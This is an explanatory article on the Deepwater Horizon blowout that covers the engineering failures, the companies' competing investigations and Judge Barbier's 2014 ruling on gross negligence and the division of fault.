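# Liability for the Deepwater Horizon disaster: the Bly report, the gross negligence ruling and deterrence

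## The blowout, the companies involved and the law on who pays

The Deepwater Horizon disaster was an oil-well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well, which BP operated about 50 miles off Louisiana, then rose to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days in the largest spill ever in US waters. About 3,000 lawsuits followed, with more than 100,000 named claimants. Much of the litigation concerned how much BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton were each to blame. The case also bears on whether companies in dangerous industries take more care when they know they will have to pay for the harm they cause.

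The fullest account of the physical events is in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), which Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana issued after a trial without a jury. Barbier relied mostly on BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) for the pressure readings. It is known as the Bly report after Mark Bly, the BP safety head who led the internal investigation.

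### How a deepwater well holds back oil and gas

The Macondo well began on the seabed under about 5,000 feet of water and ended 18,360 feet below the rig's deck, so about 13,000 feet of it ran through rock. Rock at that depth holds oil, gas and brine in its pores under great pressure, and they can escape through a drilled hole. Drillers keep them in by filling the hole with a dense fluid called "mud". While the mud's pressure is higher than that of the fluid in the rock, the well is overbalanced and nothing enters. If the mud becomes too light, the well is underbalanced and fluid flows in. Drillers call this inflow a kick, and it becomes a blowout if nobody stops it.

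Mud that is too heavy can also lead to a kick, because it cracks the rock and drains into the cracks, which lowers the pressure in the well. The driller has to keep the mud between too light and too heavy, and at Macondo that range was narrow. The well kicked in October 2009 and again in March 2010. On 4 April 2010, all the mud that the crew pumped down drained into fractures at the bottom of the well. BP spent five days repairing the rock, partly with a thick plugging fluid called lost circulation material. Some of that material stayed on the rig unused and is relevant to later events.

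As the hole deepens, the crew lines it with wide pipe, called casing, and pumps cement around the pipe to seal the well off from the surrounding rock. A long pipe called the riser connects the well at the seabed to the rig above. The blowout preventer, at the foot of the riser, is a stack of valves and cutting rams meant to close the well in an emergency.

By 9 April BP had stopped drilling. According to the court, the project was then $60 million over budget and 54 days late, and each further day cost about $1 million. What remained was "temporary abandonment": securing the well so that the rig could leave and another could come later to turn it into a producing well. The mud in the riser and the blowout preventer would both go with the rig, so cement had to take over their job. BP's plan had four steps:

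1. Set a cement plug at the bottom of the well.
2. Replace some of the mud with seawater and carry out a negative pressure test, to check that the well was sealed.
3. Replace all the mud above 8,367 feet with seawater.
4. Set a second cement plug just above that depth.

The well blew out during step 3.

### Who did what

BP held the lease and was the operator. It studied the geology, designed the well, obtained the permits and oversaw the contractors. According to *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* (Ramseur, 2011), a briefing for Congress, BP owned 65% of the well, Anadarko 25% and MOEX 10%. BP's senior representatives on the rig, the well site leaders Don Vidrine and Bob Kaluza, had the final say on whether a well test had passed.

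Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed its crew. The rig had drilled about 50 wells since 2001, all but one of them for BP. Transocean's drill crew carried out the tests, had the main duty to watch the well at all times, and could close the blowout preventer without asking BP. Any of them could also stop the work if something looked wrong, and BP could not force them to go on. BP decided whether a test had passed, but Transocean could refuse to act on that decision, so the two companies could later dispute who was responsible.

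Halliburton supplied the cement and the mudloggers, who monitored the well data as a second check and had to report anything unusual to the drill crew. BP's engineers in Houston could see Halliburton's data live. Cameron made the blowout preventer to a configuration that BP and Transocean chose. Barbier dismissed all claims against Cameron during the trial.

### The negative pressure test

Late on the morning of 20 April, the crew pumped extra fluid into the well to check for outward leaks. The casing held 2,680 pounds per square inch (psi) for half an hour. But a plug sat above the lowest part of the casing, so the test did not check the cement at the bottom, which had to keep the oil out.

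The crew checks this with the negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to imitate conditions after the rig has gone. They swap part of the mud for seawater, close a seal in the blowout preventer so that the mud in the riser no longer presses on the well, bleed the remaining pressure down to zero, and wait. If the pressure stays at zero, or nothing flows from an open pipe, the well is sealed. If pressure returns or anything flows out, fluid is getting into the well. Federal rules did not expressly require the test in 2010, but nobody at trial disputed that safety depended on it, and the experts agreed on how to read it. Transocean's own expert, Calvin Barnhill, testified that "the tie goes to the failed test", meaning that an unclear result should be treated as a failure.

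The test should have been fairly short, but it took three hours, from 4:55 p.m. to 7:55 p.m. The crew began by watching the drill pipe, which runs down through the riser into the well, and by about 5:30 p.m. its readings were wrong. Vidrine then told them to switch to the kill line, a separate pipe that runs outside the riser from the rig to the blowout preventer. Between 6:00 and 6:35 p.m. the pressure on the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 psi and stayed there. At about 7:07 p.m. the crew opened the kill line and watched it for thirty minutes. Nothing came out, and its pressure was zero.

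Both pipes led into the same well, so their pressure readings should have matched. The court concluded that the drill pipe reading was correct and that the 1,400 psi came from the oil reservoir. The kill line was probably blocked. BP had used the leftover lost circulation material as a spacer, a layer of fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart, and one of BP's experts compared it to tar or molasses.

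The men on the rig discussed the 1,400 psi at length and attributed it to a "bladder effect", which could supposedly make pressure show on the drill pipe even when the well was sound. On that basis, the well site leaders declared the test a success at about 7:55 p.m., and the Transocean crew agreed. When Kaluza set out the theory in an email five days after the accident, a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks. BP's investigators found no evidence that the effect was possible, and no witness at trial had heard of it as a reason to pass a test.

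### From the test to the explosion

The crew reopened the seal in the blowout preventer, which put the weight of the mud in the riser back on the well and briefly held the oil down again. At about 8:00 p.m. they started to pump seawater down the drill pipe, pushing the mud up and out. The column became lighter as the mud left, and at about 8:52 p.m. the well became underbalanced and oil and gas began to flow in.

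The first signs of the blowout were faint. Between 9:01 and 9:08 p.m. the pressure on the drill pipe rose by 100 psi when it should have been falling. The crew then stopped the pumps for six minutes for an environmental check on the returning fluid, and the pressure rose by another 246 psi. There is no evidence that anyone noticed either change or understood what it meant. Just before 9:30 p.m. the crew noticed odd readings and shut off the pumps to investigate, but they did not close the well. Oil and gas passed the blowout preventer no earlier than about 9:38 p.m. and entered the riser, where no valve could stop them.

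Mud spilled onto the rig floor a few minutes later. The crew closed parts of the blowout preventer. The flow from the riser went into a device for removing small amounts of gas from mud, rather than over the side, and soon overwhelmed it. Gas spread across the deck from 9:46 p.m. and exploded at 9:49 p.m.

The blowout preventer had one more defence, a pair of rams that were supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well automatically if the preventer lost power, hydraulic pressure and contact with the rig. Either of two control units could trigger the rams. The court found that neither did on 20 April, because one had a battery that was too weak and the other had a coil wired backwards. An underwater robot triggered the rams on the morning of 22 April, but by then the drill pipe had moved partly out of reach of the blades, and the well stayed open.

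Eleven people died and at least seventeen others were injured. The rig burned until it sank on 22 April, breaking the riser. Engineers capped the well on 15 July and used a relief well to seal it permanently with cement in September. According to Ramseur, more than 200 million gallons of oil had escaped by then, though BP recovered about a sixth of it directly.

### The rules on who pays

Four bodies of rules applied, and they did not use the same test of blame.

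The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes a "responsible party" liable for a spill whether or not it was careless, with narrow defences such as war or an act of God. For an offshore well, the responsible party is whoever holds the lease or permit for the area, as defined in the U.S. Code's *Oil Pollution Liability and Compensation* (2011). For oil from the Macondo well, that meant BP and its partners, not Transocean. The responsible party must pay for the clean-up and for damages, including harm to wildlife and property, lost profits, and lost tax revenue. A shrimper or a hotel owner can therefore claim damages without proving that anyone was at fault.

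In exchange, the Act limits the bill. The text in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* sets the limit for an offshore facility at "the total of all removal costs plus $75,000,000": clean-up without limit, and at most $75 million for everything else. Beyond that a federal trust fund, paid for mainly by a tax on oil, covered up to $1 billion per spill. Three things lift the cap:

- gross negligence or willful misconduct that caused the spill
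- a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation that caused it
- failure to report the spill, to cooperate with the clean-up, or to obey official orders

The first two also apply when a contractor is at fault, so a safety violation by Transocean could remove BP's protection. BP waived the cap in this case, but its size became a separate political dispute.

The Clean Water Act adds civil penalties, which go to the government rather than to those harmed. In 2010 the maximum was $1,100 per barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. Two federal regulations gave different figures for the higher rate, $4,000 and $4,300, and Barbier did not decide in 2014 which applied. He defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances require, or a failure to use even slight care.

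Maritime law applied because a floating rig counts as a vessel. It divides responsibility among the wrongdoers by percentage, known as comparative fault, and allows punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, for reckless or willful conduct. Under an old rule, shipowners can also limit what they owe to the value of the vessel after the accident, plus any freight money due, unless they knew or should have known of the fault that caused the accident. Transocean, whose rig had sunk, asked for that limit. The limit does not apply to claims under the Oil Pollution Act.

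Finally, the companies' contracts contained indemnities, which are promises by one company to bear another's liabilities. An indemnity changes who ultimately pays, but the victim can still recover in full. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012) on Transocean's indemnity quotes the 1998 drilling contract at length. Under that contract, Transocean bore the risk of pollution that began on or above the surface of the water, and BP bore the rest, even where Transocean's negligence had caused it. Halliburton had a similar promise from BP.

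BP argued that these promises could not cover gross negligence, but it lost on that point in January 2012. As Courthouse News Service reported, Barbier held that BP must cover other people's compensation claims against Transocean over oil from below the surface, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. Each company would still have to pay its own punitive damages and Clean Water Act penalties. Barbier's *Order and Reasons* (2012) on the Halliburton contract reached the same result five days later and added that fraud could void the indemnity. BP was then accusing Halliburton of hiding the results of its cement tests.

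### Why everyone blamed everyone else

BP started in the worst position. It owed the clean-up and the damages whoever was at fault, and it had promised to cover many of its contractors' liabilities as well. To shift any of that cost, it had to show that the contractors had done something serious enough to void their protections under the contracts. Fraud might void them all. Gross negligence would let BP pursue Transocean and Halliburton for its own losses, but would leave the indemnities in place. The contractors wanted to be found merely careless or, better still, not at fault, because BP would then pay most of what they owed. A finding of recklessness would expose them to punitive damages, which BP did not have to cover.

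Trying to prove a contractor grossly negligent was awkward for BP, because success might raise BP's own penalty too. BP had estimated its fines at about $3.5 billion, but according to Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012), the maximum could pass $20 billion if BP "or its contractors" had been grossly negligent.

Offshore Engineer's *Macondo comes to court* multiplied the common estimate of about 5 million barrels by $4,300, the maximum penalty per barrel for gross negligence, to get $21.5 billion. Without gross negligence, the maximum is $1,100 a barrel, or $5.5 billion. On that estimate, a finding of gross negligence exposed BP to a further $16 billion, though BP could dispute the number of barrels and later did.

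## How BP, Transocean and Halliburton each explained the blowout

BP was the first of the three companies to publish a full account of the accident, releasing the Bly report on 8 September 2010. Transocean published its own report in June 2011, and Halliburton made its case in press statements and later in court. Lawsuits were already under way, and each company put most of the blame on the others. In 2014 Judge Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana had to decide which parts of their accounts to believe.

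### BP: eight failures and no single cause

BP ordered its investigation within 24 hours of the accident. According to BP, the team included more than 50 specialists from inside and outside the company, in fields such as cementing, well control and blowout preventers. They had some of the live data the rig had sent ashore, company documents, testimony from public hearings and their own interviews. Bly acknowledged that most of the interviews were with BP employees, according to WBUR's *Regret, Apology Not Part Of BP's Oil Spill Report*. The contractors gave only limited cooperation, The Independent reported, and the blowout preventer had been raised from the seabed only the week before BP published its report.

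The team used a fault tree. They started with an event, such as oil getting into the casing, and listed everything that could have caused it. They did the same for each of those causes, then used the evidence to confirm or rule out each branch. They were looking for "critical factors", meaning events or conditions without which the accident would not have happened or would have been less severe.

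The Bly report opens with a page of disclaimers. The investigation team did not measure anyone's conduct against legal standards or try to decide whom to believe when witnesses disagreed. It kept no verbatim record of the interviews and did not ask interviewees to check the notes.

Bly's team concluded that no "single action or inaction" had caused the accident. On this view the well had a series of barriers, run by several companies, and all of them failed in turn. The Bly report has eight findings:

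1. The cement around the casing did not keep the oil and gas out. This was Halliburton's cement, although the team also criticized quality assurance and risk assessment, which were partly BP's job.
2. The barriers inside the bottom of the casing failed too. One was more of Halliburton's cement, and the other was a valve assembly called the float collar, made by Weatherford.
3. BP's well site leaders and Transocean's crew accepted the negative pressure test although the well was not sealed.
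4. Transocean's crew did not notice the inflow until oil and gas had passed the blowout preventer.
5. The crew's attempts to regain control failed. It sent the flow to the gas-removing device, called the mud-gas separator, when sending it overboard might have bought time.
6. The separator, part of Transocean's rig, vented gas onto the deck.
7. The rig's fire and gas system did not prevent the gas from igniting. The ventilation, also Transocean's, probably carried gas into the engine rooms.
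8. The blowout preventer's emergency functions did not seal the well. Cameron had made it and Transocean maintained it.

This was a serious case against Transocean in particular, which was mainly responsible for watching the well. Even after a bad cement job and a misread test, the crew could have kept the oil off the rig by closing the well in time.

Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on a panel investigating the spill, complained that BP took explicit responsibility for only "half of one" of its eight findings. His count is about right, because only the third finding names BP's own staff, and it names Transocean's as well. WBUR found the word "fault" 20 times in the report, but only once in the same sentence as BP's name. Bly replied that the report reconstructed events and was not meant to focus on blame. His team also left possible "systemic issues" for later work,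 and so said little about how BP was managed.

### Transocean: BP gave the crew a bad well and did not warn them

Transocean first responded by calling the Bly report "self-serving" and blaming BP's "fatally flawed well design". Summarizing its own report, Transocean (2011) said BP knew that the range of safe mud pressures was shrinking and feared that heavy mud or cement would crack the rock. BP could have changed the casing design, Transocean said, but kept it and chose a light cement foamed with nitrogen, in a small quantity that left little room for error.

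BP then went through at least five plans for leaving the well in the eight days before the blowout. Under the last plan, the crew would remove mud before anyone had tested the cement at the bottom or set a second plug. Transocean said BP did not tell the drill crew how uncertain the cement was or how little it had been tested, so the crew reasonably believed the well was sound. Transocean accepted that the test should not have passed, but stressed that BP had approved it. It also maintained that the blowout preventer was in good order and that the flow had bent the drill pipe out of the rams' reach.

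Barbier accepted part of this account in court. He agreed that BP's approval of the test had probably misled people on the rig into thinking the well was secure. He also found that profit drove three of BP's choices: drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipping a check on the cement, and using leftover plugging material as a spacer during the test.

Transocean's defense of its own conduct fared much worse. The crew had shut off the pumps by 9:31 p.m., and pressure then built up in the drill pipe. Every drilling expert in the case, including Transocean's, thought the crew should then have checked for flow and closed the well at once. The crew did neither for about ten minutes. The oil did not pass the blowout preventer until at least 9:38, so a prompt response would probably have prevented the explosion.

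The claim about the blowout preventer failed as well. Transocean's policy was to replace the batteries in the control units every year, but one unit's main battery dated from November 2007. In February 2010 the company learned that the batteries in a spare unit had run down in less than a year. A supervisor tried to check the installed batteries but could not do so while the preventer was on the well, and there is no evidence that anyone followed up. According to Transocean's senior subsea supervisor, nobody had tested the automatic closing function in eight years. The experts disagreed about whether the rams could have cut the pipe on the night of 20 April, but Barbier found that they more likely than not could have done so and would have sealed the well.

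The rig's captain could have triggered a sequence that closed the well and released the rig from it, but he believed he needed another manager's permission, even with the rig on fire. Barbier blamed this on unclear company rules and poor training. He thought that triggering the sequence when the gas alarms sounded would have been too late to prevent the explosions but would have cut off the fire's fuel.

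### Halliburton: cement often fails, and BP should have caught it

Halliburton called the Bly report inaccurate and incomplete. It said in a statement that contractors "do not specify well design or make decisions regarding testing procedures", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Transocean, Halliburton blast BP report on cause of blowout, oil spill*. Insurance Journal (2010) quoted an energy investment firm's view that "this is BP's well" and reported Halliburton's statement that BP had fully indemnified it.

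Halliburton gave a longer defence in October 2010, after a laboratory working for a presidential commission had failed to make a stable foam from the company's recipe. Halliburton (2010) objected that the laboratory had used off-the-shelf materials, whereas its own tests had used the blend from the rig. Halliburton's last test before the blowout had produced a stable foam. BP then asked for more retarder, an additive that slows setting, and Halliburton admitted that it never tested the foam's stability at the new dose.

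Halliburton's better argument held even if the cement was bad. Cement jobs fail fairly often, so the industry has ways to detect and repair bad ones. One is a cement bond log, which uses sound to judge whether the cement has sealed the space around the casing. The people and equipment to run one were on the rig, but BP decided not to. BP then misread the negative pressure test, which would also have revealed the problem. Halliburton had also recommended 21 centralizers, devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP used six, although 15 more had arrived by helicopter.

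### What the official investigations found

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed, reported in January 2011. In *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011), it traced most of the mistakes to "a failure of management" and concluded that better management by all three companies would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. Rusch noted in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* that the commission also called the root causes systemic and that the mistakes made it doubt the safety culture of the whole industry.

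In September 2011 the Coast Guard and BOEMRE, the federal agency then in charge of offshore drilling, finished a joint investigation. They identified the failure of the cement at the bottom of the casing as the central cause and held BP "ultimately responsible" for safe operations, according to PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses*. They also found serious failings by both contractors, Transocean and Halliburton.

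BP was better off if investigators blamed all three companies than if they blamed BP alone. When Halliburton sued BP that same month, BP (2011) cited the investigations published by then as evidence that several parties were to blame.

### Why the cement failed

By the end of the trial, the parties broadly agreed that the oil had entered the casing near the bottom, but they disagreed about why the cement had not stopped it. If the cement mix was defective, much of the blame would fall on Halliburton.

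BP blamed the cement mix. Nitrogen bubbles make cement light, but the cement seals properly only if the bubbles stay evenly spread. In BP's theory, the bubbles broke out of the cement and left paths for the oil, which flowed down the outside of the casing and in through the holes at the bottom. The oil then passed through the cement inside the casing and the float collar.

Halliburton's expert, Dr. Beck, had a different explanation. While a crew lowers casing into a well, a tube holds the float collar's valves open so that mud can pass through. The crew then pumps hard to force the tube out, and the valves close. On 19 April this took nine attempts. On the ninth, the pressure reached 3,142 psi and suddenly dropped. Mud then circulated at 340 psi instead of the predicted 570. Well site leader Bob Kaluza said at the time that they might have "blown something higher up in the casing".

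Beck argued that debris had clogged the collar, which broke instead of closing, and that the sudden release of pressure then burst the casing just below it. The casing was already bent, because the crew had pushed it into debris with as much as 140,000 pounds of force. The cement flowed out through the breach and turned upwards, so none reached the oil-bearing rock below.

Barbier accepted Beck's theory. A hole in the casing explained the low circulating pressure, which BP could explain only by assuming that the predicted pressure was wrong. The 1,400 psi reading during the negative pressure test also supported the theory, since closed valves should have held back far more pressure than that. BP's modeller had run hundreds of simulations of the well, but none with a hole in the casing. Barbier conceded that Beck's chain of failures also looked unlikely, but he thought it had more evidence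 than BP's.

He therefore found that the cement mix was unstable but had not caused the blowout, because even perfect cement cannot seal a well if it is in the wrong place. His conclusion is consistent with the official finding that the cement barrier failed, but it undercuts the explanation in BP's first finding.

BP and Halliburton were both at fault for the bad cement mix. It was left over from another well and contained a defoamer, an additive that breaks up bubbles. Halliburton's internal procedures advised against foaming cement that contained defoamer. BP knew about the defoamer, saved money by using the leftover mix, and went ahead without a successful stability test. Halliburton had run its tests late and did not disclose all of the results to BP. Most of the results indicated that the foam was unstable.

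### The test and the 8:52 p.m. call

Neither BP nor Transocean could defend its handling of the negative pressure test, because both had admitted negligence in it in criminal pleas in 2012 and 2013. Barbier held both responsible, but BP more so, because it had the final say on the result, had engineers ashore to consult, and had chosen the spacer that probably blocked the kill line.

BP tried to shift some of the blame onto the Transocean crew. Vidrine had told BP's investigators that the crew found his worry about the drill pipe funny. Barbier gave that little weight, partly because a BP trainee who was there testified that the crew had worked seriously on the problem. The investigators' notes also attributed the "bladder effect" theory to Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor who died in the explosion. Barbier thought it more likely came from Kaluza, who had defended it in detail after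 the accident.

BP had a chance to correct the mistake less than an hour after the test ended. At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine phoned Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston, to ask about testing the next cement plug. Neither man testified at trial, so the evidence about the call comes from notes of Hafle's interview with BP's investigators on 8 July 2010. Hafle's lawyers and BP's in-house counsel attended the interview.

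According to the notes, Vidrine mentioned that the kill line had shown no pressure while the drill pipe still had some. Hafle told him this could not happen in a properly arranged test and suggested there might be trapped pressure or a valve in the wrong position. Vidrine said he was fully satisfied because he had watched the kill line for thirty minutes and seen no drip. Hafle assumed Vidrine had ruled out a problem. Hafle told the investigators that he had lacked the full context and had not been sure which of the two tests Vidrine meant.

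The call started at 8:52 p.m., just as oil began to enter the well by BP's own estimate, and ended at 9:02. The oil did not pass the blowout preventer until about 9:38, 36 minutes later. To repeat the test, the crew would first have had to stop the pumps and close a seal in the preventer, and those two steps alone would have secured the well.

Hafle, who already expected a poor cement job, could have asked which test Vidrine meant or looked up the readings on his desk computer. Vidrine already had the context, because he had approved the test himself. He had another chance to act when the pumps stopped at 9:08 for the environmental check, but at 9:14 he ordered the crew to resume. There is no evidence that he told them about the call.

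The Bly report omits all of this and reports no sign that the men on the rig had "consulted anyone outside their team" about the odd reading. Barbier called the statement "patently false", because the investigators' own notes described the call and members of the Bly team admitted at trial that they had known of it.

Bly testified that the team left the call out because it came after Vidrine had accepted the test. Steve Robinson, another member of the team, said he had not seen it as a cause, since nobody interpreted the test during the call. Barbier found both explanations "untenable", because there had still been plenty of time to stop. He inferred that the team understood the call's importance and omitted it to spare BP further blame, though he cited no instruction to leave it out.

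The rest of the report makes Bly's explanation harder to accept. In the fourth finding, Bly's team criticized Transocean's crew for missing signs of inflow in roughly the 40 minutes before the crew acted, a period that began at about the time the call ended. The team counted Transocean's missed chances after the test but not BP's. The call also fits the team's own definition of a critical factor, because it could have led someone to close the well.

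### Halliburton's deleted simulations

In May 2010 Halliburton's cementing technology director, Anthony Badalamenti, had a colleague run computer simulations of the Macondo cement job with six centralizers and with 21. The simulations showed little difference between the two, which weakened one of Halliburton's main complaints about BP. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence in Connection with Deepwater Horizon*, Badalamenti told the colleague to destroy the results. In about June a more experienced employee ran the simulations again, got the same result, and deleted them after Badalamenti told him to "get rid of" them. Forensic attempts to recover the original files failed.

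In October 2010, some four months later, Halliburton was still publicly citing BP's choice of six centralizers as a possible route for the oil.

Halliburton pleaded guilty in 2013 to one misdemeanor. It received the maximum fine of $200,000 and three years' probation, and separately agreed to give $55 million to a wildlife foundation, according to DW's *Halliburton 'guilty' in BP spill* (2013). The sentencing judge credited the company for reporting the deletions itself and trying to recover the data. Prosecutors also charged Badalamenti. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious", citing the deleted simulations and some cement tests done "off the side" after the accident. But he assigned the company no legal fault for the cement because the mix had not caused the blowout.

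### Companies investigating themselves

Barbier relied on the Bly report's pressure data even though he rejected its statement about whom the men on the rig had consulted. Much of what is known about the well that night comes from Halliburton's monitoring system, which sent its readings ashore. BP could not easily misstate those readings because others could check them. By contrast, few people outside BP knew what Hafle had told its investigators.

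Like BP, Transocean was more reliable in its report about the other company's failures than about its own. It wrongly insisted that the blowout preventer was properly maintained, when the device had a weak battery and a faulty valve, as BP's team said.

The lawsuits also made it harder for Transocean to discuss the findings openly. Bill Ambrose, who led the company's investigation, testified to Congress in October 2011 about the Coast Guard and BOEMRE report. In *Oversight Hearing on the BOEMRE/U.S. Coast Guard Joint Investigation Team Report*, Ambrose (2011) described new standard procedures for negative pressure tests and an updated well control manual. But he said he could not respond to the official findings because of legal limits on the use of the reports and the continuing litigation.

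Removing the threat of lawsuits would not necessarily make companies investigate themselves honestly, because they would still worry about their reputations, contracts and criminal charges. The trial also required Bly and Robinson to explain under oath why they had left out the call. An internal report can be good evidence of how equipment failed, especially when outsiders hold the same data. Its account of the company's own decisions deserves much less trust until someone outside the company has read the interview notes.

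## The gross negligence ruling and the $20.8 billion settlement

Judge Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled on fault on 4 September 2014, more than a year after the trial. BP had already admitted negligence in its guilty plea, so the main question was whether its conduct warranted the higher Clean Water Act penalty. Congress had reserved that penalty for "gross negligence or willful misconduct" without defining either term, and BP and the United States disagreed about what gross negligence meant.

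### What counts as gross negligence

Both sides accepted that gross negligence requires an extreme departure from ordinary care. The government argued that this was enough, while BP argued that it also requires a "culpable mental state", meaning that the person knew of the risk and went ahead anyway, indifferent to the safety of others. In effect, BP equated gross negligence with recklessness. The difference mattered because the men on the rig seem to have believed their explanation for the pressure on the drill pipe, and someone who believes a bad theory can be extremely careless without knowing that he is taking a risk.

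Barbier sided with the government, mainly because of the wording of the law. Both sides agreed that "willful misconduct" already covered recklessness. If "gross negligence" also meant recklessness, Congress would have had little reason to list it separately. The Oil Pollution Act also uses both terms together, but in another clause it gives a polluter's guarantor a defence for willful misconduct alone. Barbier inferred that Congress saw them as different kinds of conduct.

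The history of the law also suggests that Congress meant the higher penalty to require less than recklessness. Before 1990 the penalty required "willful negligence", which a federal appeals court had read as reckless disregard of the consequences. Congress then changed the phrase to "gross negligence" in a law meant to make penalties a stronger deterrent.

BP also quoted the congressional debates, where Representative Synar had described gross negligence and willful misconduct together as intentional or reckless. Barbier noticed that BP had cut a sentence from the middle of the quotation, in which Synar said that courts consider gross negligence "an extreme departure from reasonable conduct". Barbier thought the debates showed, at most, that members of Congress had conflicting views.

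In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Barbier's, had discussed gross negligence in *United States v. Citgo*, a case about an oil refinery, but so vaguely that either side could claim support from it. Barbier therefore also considered whether BP had been reckless, and found that it had. He meant this finding to preserve the ruling even if BP's definition of gross negligence was right.

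Barbier's fallback was not quite as secure as he made it sound. His definition of recklessness covers people who know the alarming facts but fail to see the danger, if a reasonable person would have seen it. He found that well site leader Don Vidrine knew about the conflicting pressure readings, and that a reasonable person in Vidrine's job would have expected deaths and severe damage if the work went on. He did not find that Vidrine himself expected them. BP's definition required actual awareness of the risk, so BP still had an argument on appeal, at least about Vidrine.

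### The misread test

One of Barbier's two alternative grounds for his conclusion was the negative pressure test alone, including the failure to repeat it after Vidrine's 8:52 p.m. call with Mark Hafle, the senior engineer in Houston.

He started from the principle that care must rise with the danger, and cited an 1822 example from Justice Joseph Story. A person who briefly leaves a bag of apples unguarded in the street is guilty of ordinary neglect at most. If the bag holds jewels or gold, the same act is gross negligence.

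The potential harm at Macondo was enormous, and the chance of it was unusually high. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive in 2010, estimated that the company was drilling about 20 deepwater wells around the world and considered at most five of them "higher risk", including Macondo. BP's choices about the cement added to the risk. Because it had skipped the cement bond log, the negative pressure test was the only remaining way to find out whether the cement had worked. Vidrine and Hafle both knew about the earlier trouble with the casing valves, which should have made them even more suspicious.

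Repeating the test, by contrast, would have been an "extremely light burden". Barbier did not estimate the cost, but BP was spending about $1 million a day, so another three hours would have cost roughly $125,000. He cited a standard summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which compares the foreseeable risk with the burden of preventing it. Skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden is somewhat less than the risk, and substantially worse than ordinary negligence if the burden is far less.

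Under this reasoning, almost any mistake on a deepwater well could count as gross negligence, since the worst possible outcome is always terrible. Barbier anticipated this and said that not every unreasonable decision on a rig would qualify. Misreading the negative pressure test was different because safety depended directly on the test and the result was easy to read, which left little room for an honest mistake.

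### Eight careless decisions

Barbier's other ground did not depend on how bad the misreading was. Even if it was merely negligent, he held, it belonged to a series of negligent acts that together amounted to gross negligence and willful misconduct. He listed eight that had helped to cause the disaster. BP had:

- drilled the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin
- lowered the casing with its valves held open and no filter against debris
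- failed to verify that the valves had closed
- skipped the cement bond log
- used leftover plugging material as a spacer
- misread the negative pressure test
- allowed other work to go on while the crew removed the mud
- failed to give Transocean's crew a schedule for replacing the mud with seawater

The log and the spacer were among the three decisions he called "profit-driven", though the log would have cost little for a well so far over budget. A BP manager estimated that the log would take 10 to 12 hours and cost $128,000 to run, plus about $400,000 for the time of the contractor, Schlumberger. Schlumberger's own estimate was under $200,000. BP would normally have had to ship the leftover material ashore as hazardous waste, but it believed the crew could legally dump the material in the sea once it had been through the well.

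BP's drilling expert, Adam Bourgoyne, objected that drilling the last 100 feet could not have caused a blowout that happened eleven days later. Barbier thought he had a point, but found that the drilling had left the rock fragile, and that the rock then shed the debris that led to the burst casing and the misplaced cement. The government's expert, Alan Huffman, called the decision to keep drilling "one of the most dangerous things" he had seen in 20 years.

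Barbier rejected some of the accusations that BP had put money before safety. Several parties argued that BP chose a single long casing to cut costs, but he found that its engineers had debated the options properly and that cost was only one factor. He also did not find BP's system for preventing major accidents defective. His willingness to reject weaker accusations makes his three charges about profit more credible.

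The series of decisions may also be the better response to BP's argument about what gross negligence means. Barbier said the series showed "a conscious disregard of known risks", which is closer to the state of mind BP wanted the government to have to prove.

### When employees' conduct counts as the company's

BP argued that it should not pay the higher penalty for its employees' conduct unless the company had authorized or later approved it. It pointed out that the Oil Pollution Act's rules on the liability cap expressly made companies answer for employees' gross negligence, but that Congress had included no such provision in the Clean Water Act.

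Barbier again relied on the changes Congress made in 1990. Until then, the government could get the higher penalty only if the misconduct was within the owner's "privity and knowledge", which for a company meant that a manager or supervisor had to be involved. Congress deleted that requirement, and BP's reading would have replaced it with a stricter one. Barbier therefore held that the recklessness of Vidrine and Hafle counted as BP's, whatever their rank.

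The outcome for punitive damages was the opposite, because maritime law governed them. The Fifth Circuit had held in *P&E Boat Rentals* (1989) that an employee's recklessness is generally not enough to make the employer pay punitive damages. The conduct must come from corporate policy, or a policy-making official must have taken part in it or approved it.

Barbier followed the precedent reluctantly. The BP subsidiary involved existed to drill wells, its Houston office made many of the decisions, and somebody at BP had to judge the test. He remarked that oil under pressure presumably behaves the same way whether an executive or a well site leader misreads the gauges. But neither Vidrine nor Hafle made company policy, so BP owed no punitive damages. Barbier added that BP would have been liable for them under the rules in two other federal circuits, the First and Ninth. The Fifth Circuit's rule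 favours companies that leave dangerous decisions to people well below senior management.

### How Barbier divided the fault

Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, but gave no formula for the split. The law required him to weigh the number and seriousness of each company's mistakes and their role in causing the disaster.

Transocean's list of mistakes was long, from the misread test to the badly maintained blowout preventer. Barbier nevertheless found Transocean merely negligent, for several reasons:

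- BP had contributed to most of these failures, partly by passing the test.
- BP moved the test from the drill pipe to the kill line. Even BP's own expert thought the crew would have read it correctly on the drill pipe.
- The crew was paying attention. At 9:17 p.m. it reacted properly to a sudden rise in pressure that had nothing to do with the blowout.
- Transocean's worst mistakes came within minutes, in an emergency. BP had days to consider its choices.

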